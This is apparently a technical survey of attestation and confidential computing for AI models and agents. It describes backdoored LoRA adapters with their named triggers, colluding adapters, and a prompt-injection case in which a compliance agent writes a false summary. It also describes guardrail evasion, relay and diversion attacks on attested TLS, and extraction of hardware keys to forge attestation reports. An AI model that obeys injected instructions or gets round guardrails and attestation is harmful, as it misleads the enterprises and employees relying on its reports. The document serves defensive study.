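A user of a secret model may care less about its weights than about whether it resists instructions hidden in a document. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes certificates for such properties. Imamura starts from the weakness of digests for secret software, which he traces to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble. The verifier can't compute a reference value for a file it has never seen, so it has to trust the developer about everything except the file's identity.

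His remedy is an auditing program that runs inside a TEE. Anyone can inspect the program and compute its expected measurement, while the file it tests stays secret. For a language model the procedure would be:

1. The developer gives the weights to the auditor inside a confidential VM with a confidential GPU.
2. The auditor hashes the weights and runs a public set of tests, for example a benchmark of resistance to prompt injection.
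3. The hardware signs a report that contains the auditor's measurement and a digest of the record (weights digest, test configuration, result).
4. Later, an open-source server loads the weights in its own confidential VM, hashes them and includes that digest in its attestation report.
5. The user verifies both reports and checks that the two weights digests are equal.

The user then knows that the running model is the one that achieved the score. The certificate describes a completed test, so it needs no nonce, and any number of servers can reuse it. It stays valid until the hardware maker withdraws trust in the platform that issued it, and then the developer has to repeat the test. For software that developers compile from source code, a second program in a TEE links the source's digest to the compiled program's digest, a step that weights don't need.

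Imamura built a much smaller version. His prototype runs in an Intel SGX enclave, takes a Python script, checks its syntax and scans it with Bandit, a program that looks for common security mistakes. It then computes a digest of the results together with the script's digest, and puts it in a signed hardware report. The prototype covers only the issuing of certificates. He reports no timings, and the procedure for language models is still a sketch.

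A certificate shows only that a test produced a certain result, so a developer could run many audits and present only the favourable ones. If a model passes a randomised test one time in ten, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one pass. Imamura therefore advises users to specify the test configuration themselves. For a language model, the configuration should include the random seed and the number of prompts. If the tests are public, the developer can also train the model to pass them.

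### Benchmarks in an enclave

In *Attestable Audits*, a separate project with almost the same name, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) had already run such tests on a language model. Their design hides the test data from the model's provider and the weights from the auditor. Both parties encrypt their files for the same TEE, which runs the tests and publishes the signed result in a public log. Every later answer can come with evidence linking it to the model, the prompt and the audit result.

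The experiment ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B in an AWS Nitro Enclave, which had no GPU. For comparison, it also ran the same 4-bit model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

| | Enclave, 4-bit | Same number of cores, no enclave, 4-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
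| Correct answers on MMLU, a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by about 10%, but it required a larger rented machine, which made each token 2.2 times as expensive. Most of the remaining difference comes from not using a GPU. An audit of 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. At the prices in the paper's results, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The 21.7 times given in the introduction is the ratio for ordinary processors without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times, but they haven't tested this.

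A third run of the 4-bit model, on twice as many cores, scored 48.6% on MMLU. The researchers attribute such differences to random sampling. With a pass mark of 50%, the same weights would have failed in this run after passing in the other two.

A certificate also applies only to the exact weights tested. The design lets a TEE compress a model and sign a statement that links the digests of the two versions, so a provider can audit the compressed model and serve the original. Schnabl and colleagues treat the compressed model as an approximation of the original, but the gap between 51.4% and 58.9% is large, and some attacks make a model misbehave in only one of the two formats. A cautious user would accept the certificate only for the compressed model.

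For the compliance analyst, the certificate would have to cover the base model, the adapter and its settings together, since a score for base model M1 alone doesn't apply to M1 with adapter L2. Differential attestation can measure a new adapter in a fraction of a second, but the full audit would have to be rerun for it.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the verifier learns | What stays secret | Cost | Whom or what to trust |
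|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digest | Whether a file is the expected one | The file, unless someone can guess its contents | About 0.2 s or less for the analyst's adapter | Whoever measures the file and whoever supplies the reference value |
| Fine-tuning integrity | Whether an update stays within a limit | Both models' weights | 6.2 min to prove and 10.5 ms to verify for GPT-2, in a prototype | The base model's provider, the cryptography and its setup |
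| ZKLoRA | Whether an adapter processed given inputs correctly | A and B, if the contributor limits requests | For Llama 3.1 8B, about 48 s to prove and 1 to 2 s to verify per matrix | The cryptography and its setup, and the buyer's own run of the base model |
| Audit in a TEE | How a model scored on a particular test | The weights, and in one design the test data | The time of the test, at 2.2 times the normal price on a processor | The hardware maker, the auditing program and the choice of test |

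Some proof systems require a setup that uses a secret random number, which somebody has to destroy afterwards because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Systems without such a setup produce larger proofs. An audit in a TEE avoids this problem but depends on the hardware. Imamura recommends that a neutral party host the audit, because a developer with physical access to the machine might extract its signing key.

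Neither kind of zero-knowledge proof shows which weights a server is running. A fine-tuner could prove that W* is a modest update and then deploy different weights. The proof is useful to a remote user only if the server's attestation report contains a digest or commitment that matches the one in the proof.

With a TEE, the enterprise might not need a cryptographic proof of the update. Imamura's auditor can run any program, including one that loads both models, subtracts their weights and computes the norm and rank of the difference. The program could allow for rounding by ignoring tiny deviations from low rank, and it would need neither polynomials nor a setup. The report would give the enterprise a measured size for the change and the digests of both models, while the weights stayed secret. The enterprise would have to trust the chip maker, as it already does whenever it accepts an attestation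 report.

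## What valid evidence does not rule out

Even if a report from the compliance analyst passes every check, with valid signatures, a fresh nonce and digests that all belong to one approved release, the analyst may still clear a fraudulent record or expose salaries. The approved adapter could contain a backdoor, an attacker could mislead the running agent, or the report could be forged.

### A backdoor in the approved model

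Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as Omega's defence against backdoors from model providers. It stops the cloud operator from swapping base model M1 for a backdoored copy. They claim only that it ensures agents and users get the model they intended to use.

If the provider trained the backdoor into M1 before releasing it, attestation does not detect it. The provider publishes the digest of the backdoored file, the enterprise copies that digest into the manifest, and every report matches. Removing the backdoor on the way to the server would change the weights and cause a mismatch.

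The enterprise's own adapter could also contain a backdoor, since an attacker might add poisoned examples to its training data. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find it unless the tester guesses the trigger. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a tester could try each one, but there are about 16 billion sequences of two tokens. An audit in a TEE has the same limitation, because its certificate would accurately record a good score on prompts that don't contain the trigger.

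### Scanning an adapter's weights

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) look for traces of a backdoor without running the model. Because a backdoor often links one trigger to one response, they expect it to concentrate the adapter's update in a few directions, whereas ordinary training spreads the update more widely.

Singular values measure this concentration. Any matrix is a sum of simple matrices, each a column times a row, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the strength of each part. The detector computes five statistics for the update to each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) in a layer:

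- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the norm, √(Σ σᵢ²)
- the concentration, E = σ₁/Σσᵢ
- the entropy, H = −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ, where πᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

For example, an update with singular values 4, 3 and 3 has a concentration of 0.4 and an entropy of 1.09. One with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has a concentration of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64, so it looks more suspicious. A logistic regression combines the 20 numbers into a score between 0 and 1, and the detector flags adapters above a threshold.

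The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B). Each detector was trained on 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters, then correctly classified all 100 new ones, 50 of each kind.

No single statistic would have been enough for every model. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the best statistic was kurtosis for Llama (0.98), concentration for Qwen (0.83) and entropy for Gemma (0.82). The norm scored only 0.57 to 0.61. A proof that an update has a small norm, like those of Shang and colleagues, would therefore be weak evidence against backdoors of this kind.

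The perfect score shows only that the detectors recognise new adapters similar to those they were trained on. The poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the training set, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The harmless ones came from four datasets that the detectors had also seen in training. The abstract mentions code and classification among the test tasks, but the list of test adapters includes neither.

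Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector, although they cite earlier work in which attackers made backdoors harder to detect in the weights. Their main tests use rank 16 and one layer, the 21st, on models of up to about 3 billion parameters. The compliance analyst has an 8-billion-parameter model and a rank-32 adapter in all 32 layers. The enterprise would need to train its own detector, which could take several hundred example adapters.

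Even for familiar adapters, a scan that gets 50 out of 50 results right may still make errors. If the true rate of false alarms were 5.8%, a test of 50 harmless adapters would still produce no false alarms one time in 20. A public hub that scans 10,000 harmless adapters could then get about 580 false alarms. This matters less to an enterprise that scans one new adapter a month. It could run the scan before adding the adapter's digest to the manifest and treat a low score as weak evidence of safety.

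### Adapters that are unsafe together

Scanning adapters one at a time can also miss harmful combinations. Ding (2026) found in *Colluding LoRA* that adapters which are harmless alone can make a model unsafe together, and that an existing weight-based check did not clearly distinguish them from benign adapters. If each adapter had been approved individually, the attestation report for a server running them together would contain only approved digests.

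Testing every combination of adapters soon becomes impractical, since 100 adapters form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A manifest that lists only tested combinations avoids this problem, and the analyst's manifest can forbid a second adapter.

### Attacks on the running agent

An agent can also do harm even when all its components are sound. Suppose the analyst retrieves a record containing a hidden instruction to report the employee as compliant, and it obeys by writing a false summary. Every digest still matches, and the report's hash of the summary shows that the approved analyst wrote it.

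Omega's policies wouldn't necessarily stop the false summary. They control calls to tools and to other agents because, as Bodea and colleagues argue, an agent's actions take place there. Writing summaries is the analyst's job, so writing a false one requires no forbidden call.

A policy can also contain a mistake. Suppose a rule is meant to limit an agent to one purchase, but it counts calls to a misspelt function name. The count stays at zero and the agent can make unlimited purchases, even though the policy's digest matches in every report.

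Omega's activity log is more useful after such an attack. It records language model requests, tool and agent calls, and each policy decision, and Omega returns the relevant entries with the answer. An auditor could use them to find which record the analyst fetched before it wrote the false summary. The log is tamper-evident, meaning later changes to it would show, but somebody still has to notice that the summary is wrong.

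An attacker who exploits a bug in the analyst's program can do more than mislead the language model, and Omega's threat model excludes this case. In the full design, isolation would prevent the attacker from switching the policy off. The attacker could still read the data the analyst is handling, falsify its answers and make any call the policy allows, such as querying employee records if the analyst can.

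### Proving that a safeguard ran

Many developers add a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or answers and blocks unsafe ones. A remote user can't see whether the guardrail is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to prove that it is.

One system puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program that runs in a TEE. The hardware measures the wrapper, which then loads the developer's private agent and passes its inputs and answers through the guardrail. Each proof is a signed report containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the question and answer. The user can tell which guardrail ran by comparing that measurement with one computed from the public source code. The agent stays secret and is not measured, so the user can't tell which agent the guardrail was checking.

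In 210 trials, verification detected every change to a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the report, or the answer. Running in the TEE made the guardrail and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and producing the report took another tenth of a second.

The guardrails were much less reliable than the proof. Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. At that rate, 46 of every 100 unsafe texts would get through with a valid proof that the guardrail had checked them. Loki, a fact-checking tool, missed 19% of the false statements.

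Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can look for harmful content that it lets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof. If the unmeasured agent can run commands inside the TEE, it might also bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts, not executable code.

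In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the classifier's weights were outside the TEE. The wrapper sent texts to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives access to many models. The attestation report proves that the measured program made the call, but not which weights produced the verdict. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services. Omega could identify the weights by running the classifier as another measured model and reusing its digest, as it does for the analyst's base model.

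### Reports from another machine

So far, the report has at least come from the machine that handles the data. Two attacks on attested TLS, the combination of attestation with TLS encryption, break that connection. Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, defines them as follows:

- In a relay attack, the attacker passes the verifier's challenge to a genuine machine and presents that machine's report as its own.
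- In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the connection to a compromised machine. This requires control of the network and the attestation key of any one machine in the world.

Either way, the enterprise could send its employee records to the attacker. After a relay attack, the attacker can forward each request to the real analyst and return the real answers, so the service seems to work normally.

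Diversion is possible because some protocols omit the usual proof of who runs the server. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, examined Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard, which both send attestation evidence in place of the certificate that normally identifies a server. The client then checks what software is running but not whose machine it is running on, so an attacker can divert the connection using a key stolen from an unrelated machine.

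Relay attacks exploit the timing of the evidence. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides exchange public values and derive their encryption keys, ending with the key for application data. Several systems create the attestation report during the handshake, before this key exists, so the report can't be tied to it.

In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven alternatives, including random numbers from the client, the server's public key, and combinations of these. They used ProVerif, an automatic protocol checker similar to Tamarin, and found that none of the seven prevents relay attacks.

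How much access the attacker needs depends on what the attestation report contains. If it contains only the client's random number, the attacker only has to forward that number. If it also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key. The official vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, concerns a case of the second kind in Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI, on both AMD and Intel hardware. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28509* lists physical access and side channels (unintended leaks such as timing differences) among the ways to get the key.

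A private key can also be weak from the start. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw that could make AMD's Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. The hardware signs whatever data the confidential VM supplies and doesn't check how the software generated its keys. A valid report therefore doesn't prove that only one party has the private key.

Omega is better protected against relayed reports than the designs in the study, because its report covers the public value gᵃ from its key exchange. An attacker who relays the report still can't read the requests without the private number a. This protection fails if a leaks or is predictable. The TLS key in Li and colleagues' reports is likewise useful only while its private half stays inside the VM.

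### Repairs and the vendors' reply

Sardar's remedy is to attest after the handshake and to include a secret value e from the finished connection. In outline, the report's outside data would be

H(nonce ‖ e).

An attacker in the middle has two connections, one to the client with value e₁ and one to the genuine machine with value e₂. The genuine machine signs H(nonce ‖ e₂), but the client checks for H(nonce ‖ e₁), so it rejects the report. Sardar knows of no attack on this approach, though a formal proof of its security is still in progress.

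In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose TLSLatch, a different fix for existing services that leaves the application and its TLS library unchanged. TLSLatch attests that the server's temporary key share originated inside the protected VM and holds back outgoing traffic until verification succeeds.

Sardar and colleagues first told a vendor about the relay attack in October 2025. The public record, published in March 2026, lists its severity as 7.5 out of 10. By September, the vendor Privasys had moved two of its implementations to attestation after the handshake. The researchers say that Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system remain vulnerable.

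They compare the score with those of several hardware attacks, most of them between 4 and 6, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because some physical attacks on the list have no score. These may lack one because chip makers consider them out of scope, not because they do less damage.

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026), replying for the confidential-computing vendor Anjuna, accepts the finding but says it affects one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. The research supports this point, since the seven designs fail even if the processor isolates memory and signs reports correctly.

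Van Lare recommends attesting each machine first, giving it a secret only if it passes, and then building the connection from that secret. Anjuna sells products based on this approach. Van Lare claims that it makes diversion impossible because an impostor could never pass attestation. That is true only if the hardware keys are safe, since an attacker with an extracted attestation key could pass and receive the secret.

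### Extracting the signing key

Someone who extracts the hardware's attestation key can sign a report containing any measurements they like and the verifier's latest nonce. As Help Net Security points out, a verifier can't tell from a valid signature whether it was made with an authorised key or one that an attacker has taken out of the chip.

Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* presents such an attack on servers with DDR5 memory, the current standard. The attacker needs physical access to install a device between the processor and its memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), the device costs less than $1,000 to build. The researchers extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines. They also showed how to use the stolen keys against NVIDIA's confidential GPUs to run AI workloads without any TEE protection. A dishonest operator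 could then process employee data on unprotected hardware while the enterprise believed the data was protected.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the problem to how these processors encrypt memory. While the encryption key stays the same, identical data at the same address always produce the same encrypted text, so an observer can tell when a value there repeats. Battering RAM, another attack from 2025, exploits the same property and also requires an installed device. Fixing this weakness means changing the encryption hardware inside the processor.

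AMD and Intel don't plan to correct the vulnerability to physical attacks in their existing products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that such attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that the company doesn't plan to provide mitigations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that Intel takes the same position.

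A well-guarded data centre makes physical attacks harder, as *TEE Anchor* notes, but it offers less protection against its own operator, whose staff can open the machines. Omega's threat model includes a hostile cloud operator but excludes physical attacks, so Omega protects the enterprise from an operator who misuses software but not from one who tampers with the hardware.

Guarding one data centre also doesn't help if the verifier accepts keys from anywhere. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use it in a diversion attack. The enterprise can reduce this risk by accepting only processors that its cloud provider has registered as its own. *TEE Anchor* proposes a related measure, in which an organisation endorses TEEs. Both measures require trusting somebody to know where the machines are and who can reach them.

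### Accepting an out-of-date platform

Li and colleagues could run their service only after they accepted the platform status "OutOfDate". The signature on a report from such a platform is still valid, but an attacker may be able to exploit a flaw for which the maker has already released a fix. A flaw that leaks memory could expose the employee data, and one that leaks the attestation key would let an attacker forge every digest in the report. Before relaxing its policy, the enterprise should find out which fixes are missing and set an end date for the exception.

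AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a flaw in old firmware would not affect reports from newer versions. Each processor has a secret root seed, and the hardware derives a chain of values from it:

s₂₅₅ = root seed, sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ).

Firmware version v gets a key that depends on s_v. Version 5 can compute s₃ by hashing s₅ twice, but version 3 can't reverse the hash to find s₅. Someone who breaks into version 3 should therefore be unable to sign as version 5, and a verifier that requires version 5 should be safe.

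Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeated this design on EPYC Milan, AMD's first processor generation with SEV-SNP. They extracted the root seed using software alone, which let them compute the key for every firmware version. The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to install older firmware. A cloud operator has both, and could forge a report that shows the latest firmware version and satisfies a minimum-version rule.

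Shen and Qin reported the first part of their attack to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD acknowledged the first part and published a security brief about it. Shen and Qin tested a Milan processor and make no claim about later generations, such as the one Bodea and colleagues used for Omega. On Milan, the enterprise can't solve the problem by demanding newer firmware, so it has to decide whether to accept that processor generation at all.

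An up-to-date status isn't conclusive on other processors either. According to the Ethereum forum post, the TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest level, "UpToDate". The status reflects the fixes a platform reports as installed and can't show whether somebody has extracted the platform's key.

The platform's status can also change after Omega's one-time check. If a maker announces a serious flaw a week later, the differential reports will look the same as before, so the enterprise should attest the platform again after each relevant security notice.
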